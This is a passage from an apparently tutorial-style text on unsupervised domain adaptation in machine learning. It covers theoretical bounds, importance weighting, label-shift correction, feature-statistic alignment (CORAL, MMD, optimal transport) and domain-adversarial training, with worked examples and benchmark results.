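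So the bound is useful mainly for predicting the direction of effects. Ben-David and colleagues tested this by classifying Amazon reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other kinds of product as sources. Sources at a larger estimated distance from the target gave higher target error.

They judged λ negligible for this task, since much the same words express praise whatever the product, and left it out of the calculation. Nobody can check that judgement without target labels. They point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

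### Two worlds with the same data

After the scanner change, the unlabelled target features in the two-class example form two equal bell curves, centred on 0 and 2. Suppose that in one world class A is centred on 0 and class B on 2, as before, and that in another world the two classes are swapped. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both worlds.

An algorithm that receives only these data must return the same classifier in both worlds. If it makes random choices, its probability of returning any given classifier is the same in both worlds. The fraction of target examples that the classifier gets right in one world is the fraction it gets wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. More data or a larger network would not help. In the bound, λ is 16% in the first world and 66% in the second, and every other term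 is the same.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) turned this argument into two theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error. The bound shows that the last two together are enough for adaptation, but the theorems show that covariate shift with only one of the others is not. In either case, for any algorithm and any number of examples, some target labelling satisfies both assumptions and gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

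Assuming covariate shift helps surprisingly little, even though it means that each input has the same label probabilities in both domains. One of their constructions shows why. The source inputs are the odd multiples of a small number, say 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and all belong to class 0. The target inputs are the even multiples. A threshold classifier can barely distinguish the two sets, so the divergence between them is tiny. But no number occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds whether the target inputs all belong to class 0 or all to class 1. Photographs present a similar problem, because the exact same image almost never appears twice. Covariate shift is useful only if the source covers the same inputs as the target, or if we also assume that similar inputs have similar labels.

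These are worst cases, and a new scanner doesn't swap the appearance of tumours and normal tissue. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average case. They start from a prior, which assigns a probability to each combination of source distribution, target distribution and correct labelling. An algorithm that gives each target input its most probable label, given the prior and the data, has the lowest possible average error.

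In one example, the source inputs lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2, and the target inputs lie between −1 and 1. The correct rule is a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere in the target range. Even unlimited data do not help locate it. The best guess is 0, with an average error of 25%. If the source inputs extend inwards to −0.5 and 0.5, the average error falls to about 6%, because the threshold can now often be located from the source labels.

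Target inputs that are closer to the source can also be harder to label. Dong and colleagues place the source inputs on a quarter of a circle, with a straight line through the centre as the class boundary. If the target is the opposite quarter, the source labels determine every target label, because opposite points fall on opposite sides of the line. The best average error is 12.5% if the target is a neighbouring quarter, even though its inputs are closer to the source.

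Unlabelled target data can also determine the labels completely. In another example from Dong and colleagues, the source inputs lie along a vertical line segment and the target inputs lie along a second one to its right, at an unknown height. Under the prior, the class boundary is a straight line through the midpoints of both segments. A single labelled source example anywhere but the midpoint identifies which class is on which side, and the unlabelled target inputs locate the second midpoint. The best algorithm therefore makes no errors, although half the divergence in the Ben-David bound has its maximum value of 1. The target inputs are informative only because the prior ties their position to the boundary. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that developers can rarely write down such a prior for real images, but developers make assumptions of this sort whenever they choose a method.

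Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target examples, and no more labelled source examples are needed than in ordinary learning.

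### Covariate shift and importance weighting

If covariate shift holds and every kind of target input also occurs in the source, developers can make the labelled source examples stand in for target ones. They weight each example by how much more common its input is in the target:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each source example by w(x). The weighted average of any loss over the source then equals its unweighted average over the target, because p_S(x) × w(x) = p_T(x). In the earlier example, young people make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so the weights are 0.25 for the young and 4 for the old. If the classifier errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old in both domains, the weighted source error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 26%, which equals the target error.

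A domain discriminator can supply the weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of examples from each domain and gives an input a probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c / (1 − c). An input with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size even when they are exactly right. This size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the age example, a few old people carry most of the weight, so 100 labelled examples have an effective sample size of only about 31. As the overlap between domains shrinks, the largest weights grow.

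Reweighting can also do great harm if covariate shift doesn't hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two cases with identical training data. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and belong to class 1, except those between 0.7 and 0.9, which belong to class 0. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier predicts class 1 below some threshold and class 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top 10% of the source. Reweighted training gives weight only to that top 10%, so it puts the threshold at 1. This cuts target error from 100% to 0 if the target inputs belong to class 1, as covariate shift implies, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they belong to class 0.

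Images pose a further difficulty because the weights have to reflect every difference between the domains, including those unrelated to the label. A change in slide colour would give some slides large weights and others small ones, making training noisier for no benefit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, therefore compute the weights from latent features. They train an encoder on the source labels, estimate the density ratio on its features with a domain classifier, and fit a weighted head.

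Their theory assumes that the features keep everything in the input that bears on the label. Under that assumption, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the avoidable error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+k)), where n is the number of examples, β describes how smooth the functions to be learned are, and k is the number of dimensions in which the weighting and prediction take place. With β = 2 and 96 input dimensions, the exponent is −0.02, so halving the bound takes 2⁵⁰ times as much data. With 6 latent dimensions, the exponent is −0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as much. In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants that differed in whether they used learned features and weights.

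Weighting the training examples does little for a network flexible enough to fit them all, because the weights work by changing which training errors a classifier makes, and such a network makes none. By contrast, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where.

Weighting an example's logistic loss has less effect as training continues. If the network already classifies the example correctly with a large margin m (the log-odds of the right class), the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives e^(−(m − ln w)), the same as lowering the margin by ln w. Even a weight of 256 lowers the margin by only about 5.5, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 but hardly at all once training has pushed them into the hundreds.

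Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using importance weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. These weights had a large effect early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, however, the share of test images a network classified as dogs bore no clear relation to the importance weights used to train it. The predictions of networks trained with different importance weights matched about as often as those of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

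L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, and so did batch normalisation. But with L2, the size of the effect depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), a theoretical study, found that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, importance weights affect how fast training converges.

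Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, not by input, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect, but the argument about margins applies to both kinds of weighting. Weights should still matter for a small head on a frozen encoder if the head can't fit every training example. Even then, they help only if the head's form is wrong for the task. In the two-class example, covariate shift leaves 0 as the best boundary for every value of z, so weighting would only add noise.

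### Label shift and class proportions

Under label shift, the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, so a fixed classifier mistakes one class for another at the same rate in both. We can then work out the target class proportions from its predictions on unlabelled target data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) showed this for classifiers of any kind in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

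In the two-class example, the head misclassifies 2.3% of each class. If a share s of target examples belongs to class B, the share r that the head assigns to B is

r = 0.977 s + 0.023 (1 − s)

The first part counts the B examples it gets right and the second the A examples it gets wrong. Solving for s gives

s = (r − 0.023) / 0.954

If the head assigns 88.2% of the target examples to B, the true share is 0.859 / 0.954, or 90%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class, and the error rates form a confusion matrix that the method inverts. Epidemiologists studying imperfect screening tests had a forerunner of this estimator by 1966.

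The classifier can be inaccurate, as long as its predictions differ between classes, but a less accurate one gives a less precise estimate. If the error rate is e in each class, the formula divides the sampling error in r by 1 − 2e. With 1,000 target examples, the standard error of the estimated 90% is about 1 point for the head above and about 8 points for one with a 40% error rate. At an error rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero. Every class in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise the classifier's error rates on that class are unknown.

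Lipton and colleagues retrained the classifier using the estimated proportions as class weights, but the effect of these weights fades if training goes on for long. A simpler method leaves the network unchanged and applies Bayes' rule to its output probabilities, which here raises target accuracy from 97.7% to 98.8%.

The correction can lower accuracy if the label shift assumption is wrong. After the scanner change, the classes are still equally common, but the head assigns 75% of target examples to B. Because the formula allows only for a change in class proportions, it puts the share of B at 76%. Applying Bayes' rule with this estimate moves the boundary to −0.15, when it should have moved to 1, and accuracy falls from 75% to 69%.

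Unlabelled data can expose this mistake. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source examples by the estimated proportions and comparing their inputs with the target inputs. Here, the reweighted source features cluster around −1 and 1 and the target features around 0 and 2, so label shift can't be the whole explanation. Covariate shift is harder to refute because it is compatible with any change in the inputs.

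### The assumption behind alignment

A shift such as the scanner's is neither label shift nor, for the head, covariate shift. Alignment methods need a different assumption, which Lalou and colleagues call subspace shift. It says that there is some function φ, from inputs to features, for which two equations hold:

p_S(φ(x)) = p_T(φ(x))

p_S(y | φ(x)) = p_T(y | φ(x))

The assumption is that features have the same distribution in both domains, and that a given feature vector implies the same label probabilities in both. The raw inputs need not overlap, since a photograph and a cartoon of a dog could have the same features. A head trained on source features would then do as well on the target as on the source. The assumption is stronger than it may look, because it also implies that the class proportions are the same in both domains.

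Unlabelled data are enough to test the first equation. If a discriminator can't tell source features from target features better than chance, that is evidence that the equation holds, and some methods train the encoder until this happens. The second equation involves target labels, so training without them can't enforce it directly. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that an encoder can discard information to make the domains look alike, and that the remaining features may suit the source better than the target. *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement* (Koç, Soen and colleagues, 2025) adds that pulling unlabelled target examples towards source examples can pull them towards the wrong class. The joint error λ, measured on the features, can therefore grow during training while the divergence shrinks.

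In the two-class example, the target features lie around 0 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each makes them match the source perfectly, but so does replacing each z with 1 − z. The proxy A-distance is 0 in both cases, yet the first map gives 97.7% accuracy and the second gives 2.3%. The first is preferable because a scanner plausibly moves all the features in the same direction. It is also the smaller change, since it moves every feature by 1, while the second moves the average class B feature by 3. Methods that start from a source-trained encoder and adjust it gradually tend to find small changes, which helps when the source model already classifies most target examples correctly.

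## Matching feature statistics between domains

The most direct way to align two domains is to pick a statistic of the features, such as their mean, measure how much it differs between source and target, and change the features until the difference is small. Computing the mean requires no labels, so the target data can be unlabelled. Methods range from comparing the mean of each feature to pairing individual examples. Fuller comparisons detect shifts that simpler ones miss, but they take more computation and depend on more settings.

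### The shared training recipe

Most of these methods train the encoder and head in the same way. Each training step uses one batch of labelled source examples and one batch of unlabelled target examples:

1. The encoder turns both batches into features, using the same weights for each.
2. The head classifies the source features, and a classification loss compares its predictions with the labels.
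3. A formula measures the distance between the two batches of features.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum

classification loss + λ × distance

The weight λ sets how much alignment counts relative to accuracy on the source. In most of these methods, the target examples influence the network only through the distance.

The sum needs both the classification loss and the distance. Sun and Saenko (2016) point out in *Deep CORAL* that a network trained on the distance alone could send every input to the same point, which would make the distance zero and classification impossible. Training on the classification loss alone lets the distance between the domains grow. In one of their experiments, it grew at least 100 times larger without the distance term than with it.

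A good value of λ lies somewhere in between. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, found that target accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased it. Sun and Saenko chose λ so that the two terms were roughly equal at the end of training. Long, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks*, raised it gradually, because the features are noisy at the start:

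λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The formula gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

Some simpler methods skip this joint training. They take a network that developers have already trained on the source and correct its features afterwards.

### Means and variances

In the two-class example, the new scanner raises the mean of all features from 0 to 1. Subtracting this difference from every target feature restores accuracy from 75% to 97.7%. The correction works because the classes are equally common in both domains; otherwise, the difference in means would partly reflect the class proportions.

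*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea inside the network. Its method, AdaBN (adaptive batch normalisation), leaves the network's weights unchanged but replaces the stored mean and standard deviation in each batch normalisation layer with values computed from target images. In the earlier example, AdaBN replaces the stored mean of 10 with 14, so the layer's output centres on 0 again.

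Li and colleagues first checked that these statistics differ between domains. They took images of the same classes from two collections, Caltech-256 and Bing's image search. A linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch of images came from, using only the means and variances the batch produced in one layer. This held for both early and late layers, so they corrected the statistics in every layer.

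AdaBN has no settings to tune and needs little target data. In two tests, statistics from a single batch of 64 target images gave better accuracy than the stored ones. The gain depends heavily on the shift. Li and colleagues trained a network to mark clouds in images from one satellite and tested it on images from two others. AdaBN raised the overlap between the predicted and true cloud regions, as a share of the total area the two cover, from 39.0% to 64.5% on one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% on the other. Satellites differ in the colours and range of values they record, and rescaling can largely undo these differences. When the source was Caltech-256 and the target was the noisier and more varied Bing collection, AdaBN raised accuracy only from 35.1% to 35.2%.

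AdaBN corrects each feature separately, so it can't undo a change in how features vary together. Li and colleagues chose not to correct such changes because doing so would require inverting a covariance matrix at each layer. This takes a lot of computation and is impossible when a batch contains fewer examples than the layer has features. AdaBN also requires a network with batch normalisation layers. Most transformers use layer normalisation instead, which stores no averages from the training data.

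### Covariances

A small extension of the two-class example shows why means and variances may not be enough. Let z₁ be the old feature, and add a second feature z₂ with a mean of 0 and no relation to the class. Both have a variance of 1.25 over the whole source. The head uses only z₁ and is right 97.7% of the time. Now suppose a new scanner blends the two features:

z₁′ = 0.8 z₁ + 0.6 z₂

z₂′ = 0.6 z₁ + 0.8 z₂

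Each new feature still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, so matching means and variances changes nothing. But z₁′ contains a good deal of z₂, which is only noise for this task, and accuracy falls to 84.7%. The covariance of the two features has changed from 0 to 1.2.

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, describe a linear correction called CORAL. It first normalises each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then transforms the source features to have the target's covariance matrix:

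x → x C_S^(−1/2) C_T^(1/2)

C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features. Multiplying by C_S^(−1/2) "whitens" the source features, which makes them uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Multiplying by C_T^(1/2) then "re-colours" them, which gives them the target's covariance. The developer trains a new head on the transformed source features, which still have their labels, and uses it on the target features.

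In the two-feature example, this transformation reproduces the scanner's blend exactly. The new head learns to predict class B when 0.8 z₁′ is greater than 0.6 z₂′. This rule cancels the contribution of z₂ and brings target accuracy back to 97.7%.

CORAL takes four lines of code, and Sun and colleagues ran it on 4,096 features in under a minute on a laptop. They add a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix so that the inverse exists. Accuracy hardly changed in their tests as they varied this constant from 0 to 1. But adding 1 in the two-feature example would limit the repaired accuracy to 88.7%, because the constant is nearly as large as the variances. They also argue against whitening both domains, since source and target data are likely to occupy different subspaces. Linear maps of this kind did well in the later SKADA-Bench comparison.

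Many different transformations produce the same covariance matrix, and CORAL can't distinguish between them. If the scanner had swapped z₁ and z₂, the source and target would have identical means, variances and covariances. CORAL would leave the features as they were, and the head would classify from pure noise, with 50% accuracy.

Deep CORAL turns the comparison into a distance for the shared training recipe, so that the encoder itself can learn to remove the difference. The distance is

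‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where d is the number of features and the numerator is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The two-feature example gives 2 × 1.2² / (4 × 2²) = 0.18. Sun and Saenko computed it on batches of 128 images, using the 31 outputs of the network's last layer as the features.

A covariance measures variation around a domain's own mean, so this distance doesn't depend on the means. It is 0 for the original two-class example, even though accuracy falls a lot there. Linear CORAL avoids the problem by normalising the features beforehand.

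*UniAlign* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in covariances. It classifies network traffic, for example to detect attacks, where new encryption settings or devices change the data. The method aligns several training domains with one another and uses no data from the target, in the hope that features that are stable across known networks will also be stable on a new one. Across three datasets, average accuracy rose by 2.51% over standard training. Alignment accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also smooths the training labels and averages the weights of several saved versions of the classifier.

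### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ in shape. In the swapped-feature case, the source values of z₁ form two humps and the target values form a single bell curve. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2012 as a statistical test, can detect differences of any kind. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, across a set of smooth functions.

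Searching through functions turns out to be unnecessary. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for the similarity of two feature vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / γ)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The width γ sets how far apart two vectors can be and still count as similar. The square of the MMD is then

(average k between two source examples) + (average k between two target examples) − 2 × (average k between a source and a target example)

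If the two distributions are the same, an example is on average as similar to examples from the other domain as to those from its own, so the total is 0. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the total is 0 only if the distributions are the same.

In the two-class example with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.401 within each domain and 0.324 between them. The squared MMD is 0.401 + 0.401 − 0.647, or about 0.156. Subtracting 1 from the target features brings it to 0.

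The kernel's width, set by γ, has a large effect on the squared MMD. With γ = 100, all of the examples count as similar and the squared MMD is only 0.018, close to 2/γ times the squared difference in means. A very wide kernel therefore does little more than compare means. A very narrow kernel can leave training with no useful signal about which way to move the target features. If the target features were 10 units from the source features, a kernel with γ = 1 would give each cross-domain pair a similarity of around e^(−100), and moving the target features slightly closer would barely change this. A common rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets γ from the median distance between pairs of training examples.

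Comparing every pair also takes time. With n examples per domain, the number of similarities grows as n². Long and colleagues used a cheaper estimate in both of their papers. It divides the data into groups of two source examples, s₁ and s₂, and two target examples, t₁ and t₂, and averages

k(s₁, s₂) + k(t₁, t₂) − k(s₁, t₂) − k(s₂, t₁)

over the groups. The cost grows only in proportion to n, but the estimate is noisier because it ignores most of the pairs.

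The full estimate is unbiased only if it leaves out each example's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Long and colleagues (2016) call their formula unbiased, but it includes these terms. In the two-class example with batches of 32, including them would give an average estimate of 0.037 for perfectly aligned domains. The faster estimate, which they used for training, does not include them.

The Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) (Long et al., 2015) adds MMD to AlexNet, an eight-layer image network. Early layers tend to compute general features such as edges, which carry over to new domains, so DAN keeps the first three layers fixed. It fine-tunes the next two and applies MMD to each of the last three, where features are most specific to the training task. Long and colleagues found that the domains were easier to tell apart from AlexNet's features than from the raw inputs, so ordinary training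 had made the mismatch worse.

DAN combines 33 Gaussian kernels, with widths from 1/256 to 256 times the median, to avoid relying on a single width. It gives more weight to kernels that measure a large difference between domains relative to sampling noise. Combining kernels and aligning several layers both improved accuracy. On Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, the full method reached 72.9%, versus 71.5% with one kernel and about 71.2% with one layer.

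DAN aligns each layer separately, so it can match the features and the predictions across domains without matching the relation between them. The Joint Adaptation Network (JAN), introduced in 2016, multiplies the kernels of the different layers, so two images count as similar only if both their features and their predictions are similar. For example, a feature similarity of 0.9 and a prediction similarity of 0.1 give a product of 0.09. JAN thus compares the joint distributions of features and predictions in the two domains. However, real labels train the network's predictions only on the source, so if it confidently calls a target cat a dog, JAN treats the cat as a dog.

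### Results on Office-31 and recent use

Much of the early evidence for these methods comes from Office-31. It contains 4,652 images of 31 kinds of object from three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam photographs and digital SLR photographs. Each task uses one domain as the source and another as the target, which gives six tasks. The table shows the average target accuracy over the six.

| Method | Encoder | Source-only | Adapted |
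|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | Inception-BN | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Deep CORAL | AlexNet | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| DAN | AlexNet | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| JAN | AlexNet | 70.1% | 76.0% |
| DAN | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% |
| JAN | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 84.3% |

The choice of encoder mattered as much as that of distance. ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, reached 76.1% accuracy without adaptation, slightly more than AlexNet with JAN. Alignment still helped the better encoder, as JAN raised accuracy by 8.2 points on ResNet-50 and 5.9 on AlexNet.

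These averages understate the gains on the harder tasks. The webcam and SLR domains are so similar that source-only models already reached 94% or more between them, which left little room for improvement. JAN with ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 68.4% to 85.4% on the Amazon-to-webcam task. AdaBN gained 3.9 points on that task but lost up to half a point on three others. Applying CORAL to the final features as well brought AdaBN's average to 77.2%.

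Accuracy on this dataset has since risen a good deal. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (Chaddad, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares adaptation methods and reports 91.6% for one that is designed for transformers and refines the model using its own predictions.

Engineers still use the older distances where labels are scarce. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies that detect damage to bridges, buildings and railway tracks, mostly from their vibrations. Researchers rarely have measurements of real structures failing, so they train on simulations, laboratory models or other structures, then adapt the classifier to the structure they want to monitor. Methods that match statistics, including MMD and CORAL, were consistently more common in these studies than methods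 with a domain discriminator, which Zhang and Liang attribute to their being easier to interpret. Their wider use doesn't show that they work better.

### Optimal transport

MMD measures how different two sets of features are, but it doesn't match particular source examples with particular target examples. Optimal transport does. It treats each set as a pile of earth and looks for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, use the squared distance between two feature vectors as the cost of moving a unit of earth. With n source and m target examples, the problem is to choose amounts γ_ij ≥ 0 that minimise

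Σ_ij γ_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where γ_ij is the amount that moves from source example i to target example j. Each source example must send out 1/n in total and each target example must receive 1/m. The table of amounts is the transport plan. When n = m, some cheapest plan simply pairs each source example with one target example.

In the two-class example, the optimal plan adds 1 to every source feature, for an average transport cost of 1. The mirror-image map also matches the two distributions, but it swaps the classes and has an average transport cost of 6. Optimal transport thus formalizes the assumption that a new scanner probably causes the smallest change consistent with the data.

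Courty and colleagues proved that this rule recovers some shifts exactly. Their result applies when each target feature vector is Ax + b, where x is a source feature vector, b is a fixed shift and A is a symmetric matrix that stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions without flipping any of them. The optimal plan then sends every source example to its own transformed copy. This covers the shift of +1 and the blended features, but not the swapped features, because a swap flips one direction. For the swapped features, the optimal plan reshapes each feature separately. The transported source then matches the target perfectly, but a head trained on it still has an accuracy of 50%.

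Courty and colleagues compute a transport plan between the source and target examples, move each source example to the weighted average of the target examples it is matched with, and train a new classifier on the moved examples with their original labels. They also tried penalizing plans that send source examples of different classes to the same target example. They assume that class proportions are the same in both domains, but report that small differences do little harm in practice.

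Computing an exact plan is slow. With n examples in each domain, the work grows at best as n³ log n, so doubling the data takes more than eight times as long. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the calculation several orders of magnitude faster by adding a term that favours spreading each example's earth over many destinations:

Σ_ij γ_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² + ε Σ_ij γ_ij ln γ_ij

The Sinkhorn algorithm computes the solution. It starts with a table whose entries are e^(−cost/ε), rescales the rows to the required totals, then rescales the columns, and repeats until both sets of totals match. Each pass is mostly matrix-vector multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly, as *Greedy stochastic algorithms for entropy-regularized optimal transport problems* (2018) notes. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn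 iteration*, proved that the time needed for a good approximation is nearly proportional to the number of entries in the cost table, n².

This smoothing distorts the result if ε is too large. With two source examples, at −1 and 1, and two target examples, at 0 and 2, the exact plan moves −1 to 0 and 1 to 2. With ε = 1, 98.2% of the earth still goes where the exact plan sends it. With ε = 4, only 73.1% does, and the source examples move to weighted averages of 0.54 and 1.46. With ε = 40, they move to 0.95 and 1.05. As ε grows further, every source example approaches the target mean, and the classes become impossible to separate.

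Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, brought optimal transport into the training of the encoder. They built on *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which matches features and labels together. That method needed a plan for the whole dataset, and it measured distances between raw inputs, where two pictures of the same object can be far apart because of lighting or position. DeepJDOT computes a new plan for each pair of batches and measures distances between latent features. Its cost for matching source example i with target example j is

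α ‖g(x_i) − g(x_j)‖² + β L(y_i, h(g(x_j)))

where g is the encoder, h is the head and L is the classification loss for predicting the source label y_i on the target example. A match is therefore cheap only if the features are close and the head already gives the target example something like the right label.

Each training step first holds the network fixed and finds the minimum-cost plan for the batch. It then holds the plan fixed and adjusts the encoder and head to lower the source classification loss plus the cost of the plan. If the plan matches a target image with a source image of a 7, this adjustment moves their features closer together and trains the head to classify the target image as a 7. Unlike in the basic recipe, the head therefore trains directly on target examples, using the labels of the source examples matched to them.

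Damodaran and colleagues tested DeepJDOT on four collections of digits. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and MNIST-M is MNIST with patches of photographs as backgrounds. The table gives target accuracy. The last row gives the accuracy of a network trained on target labels, which is a rough upper limit.

| Method | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST | MNIST to MNIST-M |
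|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 94.8% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Deep CORAL | 89.3% | 91.5% | 59.6% | 66.5% |
| MMD | 88.5% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepJDOT | 95.7% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| Trained on target labels | 95.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 96.8% |

DeepJDOT closed most of the gap on the three tasks where the source-only model did badly. On the easy task, Deep CORAL and MMD reduced accuracy by more than five points, so alignment can do harm when the source-only model already does well. Damodaran and colleagues ran these two methods themselves, and the methods' developers might have obtained better results.

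The label cost accounted for much of the gain on the task with photographic backgrounds, where accuracy was 92.4% with it and 82.3% without it. From USPS to MNIST, it made less than a point of difference. Leaving out the source classification loss lowered accuracy further, to 73.6% and 86.4% on these two tasks. Even with that loss, the network adapted from house numbers to handwritten digits classified only 75.7% of house numbers correctly afterwards, so a developer who needs both domains may have to keep two models.

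DeepJDOT also did well on a harder task, recognising 12 kinds of object in photographs after training on computer-generated images. It raised average accuracy over the classes from the source-only model's 28.0% to 66.9%, compared with 45.3% for Deep CORAL. But it lowered accuracy on cars from 94.7% to 87.3%.

Working in batches introduces errors. If a batch of target digits contains few 3s, the plan must still match all the source 3s, and will match some of them to 8s or 5s. Averaging over many batches doesn't remove these errors, because the average of the batch plans is not the plan for the full dataset. Larger batches reduce them. Damodaran and colleagues used 500 examples per domain for the ten digits and 3,250 for a dataset with 65 classes.

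A plan for the full dataset can match the wrong classes too. Koç and colleagues derived a bound on target error that includes a separate term for this, which they call entanglement. It measures how much the labels differ between the source and target examples that the plan matches. In their experiments, entanglement sometimes grew during training and lowered target accuracy, depending on the model, dataset and optimiser. Measuring entanglement requires target labels, as does measuring the joint error.

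## Training features to fool a domain discriminator

Methods such as CORAL and MMD measure the difference between domains with a fixed formula, while adversarial methods learn the measure during training. They train a domain discriminator to tell source features from target features, and train the encoder to increase the discriminator's errors. The discriminator can detect differences that nobody thought to measure, but training two networks against each other is harder to keep stable than training one network to reduce a fixed distance.

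### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the standard method, and Ganin and colleagues extended it under the name domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). DANN has an encoder g, a head h, and a discriminator D, a small network that takes the features and outputs the probability that they came from the target domain.

Training uses two losses. The class loss scores the head's predictions on labelled source examples. The domain loss scores the discriminator's predictions on examples from both domains, whose domain is always known. The head's weights change to lower the class loss, and the discriminator's weights change to lower the domain loss. The encoder's weights change to lower the class loss and raise the domain loss. A single objective covers all of this:

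min over g, h and max over D of [class loss(g, h) − λ × domain loss(g, D)]

Because of the minus sign, maximising over D means lowering the domain loss. The weight λ again sets how much alignment counts.

Standard training software lowers a single loss for all weights at once, so it can't optimise this objective directly. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, when the software computes how each weight affects the loss, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. In the two-class example, the new scanner makes target features too high by 1, so the discriminator learns that a high z means "target". The reversed gradient lowers the target features and raises the source features, whereas an ordinary gradient would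 raise the target features further, making them easier to recognise.

With R as the reversal layer, one training step looks like this:

```
x_S, y_S = a batch of labelled source examples
x_T      = a batch of unlabelled target examples
z_S, z_T = g(x_S), g(x_T)

class_loss  = loss of h(z_S) against y_S
domain_loss = loss of D(R(z_S)) against "source"
            + loss of D(R(z_T)) against "target"

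take one gradient step on g, h and D
    to lower class_loss + domain_loss
```

The discriminator's early gradients are mostly noise, so λ rises from 0 to 1 over training, on a schedule JAN also uses. Ganin and colleagues applied this schedule only to the encoder. They kept λ fixed at 1 for the discriminator so that it learned as fast as the head. After training, developers discard the discriminator and use the encoder and head on target inputs.

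### What a discriminator at chance implies

A discriminator with a 50% error rate gives a proxy A-distance of 0, which suggests that the divergence in the Ben-David bound is small. This inference is sound only if no discriminator of the same kind would do better and that kind is flexible enough.

Suppose a scanner moves both classes in the two-class example to 0. The simplest version of DANN uses logistic regression as its discriminator. Because the source and target means are equal here, logistic regression minimizes its loss by predicting a 50% probability of each domain for every feature. The reversed gradient is then zero, so the encoder stops adapting even though the head's target accuracy is 50%. A discriminator with a hidden layer could learn to classify features between −0.67 and 0.67 as target and all others as source, with an error rate of 22%.

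The bound concerns inputs on which two heads disagree. If each head is a threshold, those inputs form an interval, which a single threshold can't pick out. Ganin and Lempitsky describe a discriminator that can represent every such region. It runs two copies of the head side by side, then uses a small network to compute whether their outputs differ. If the best discriminator of this kind does no better than chance, the divergence is zero. In their experiments, they instead used ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers as discriminators, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

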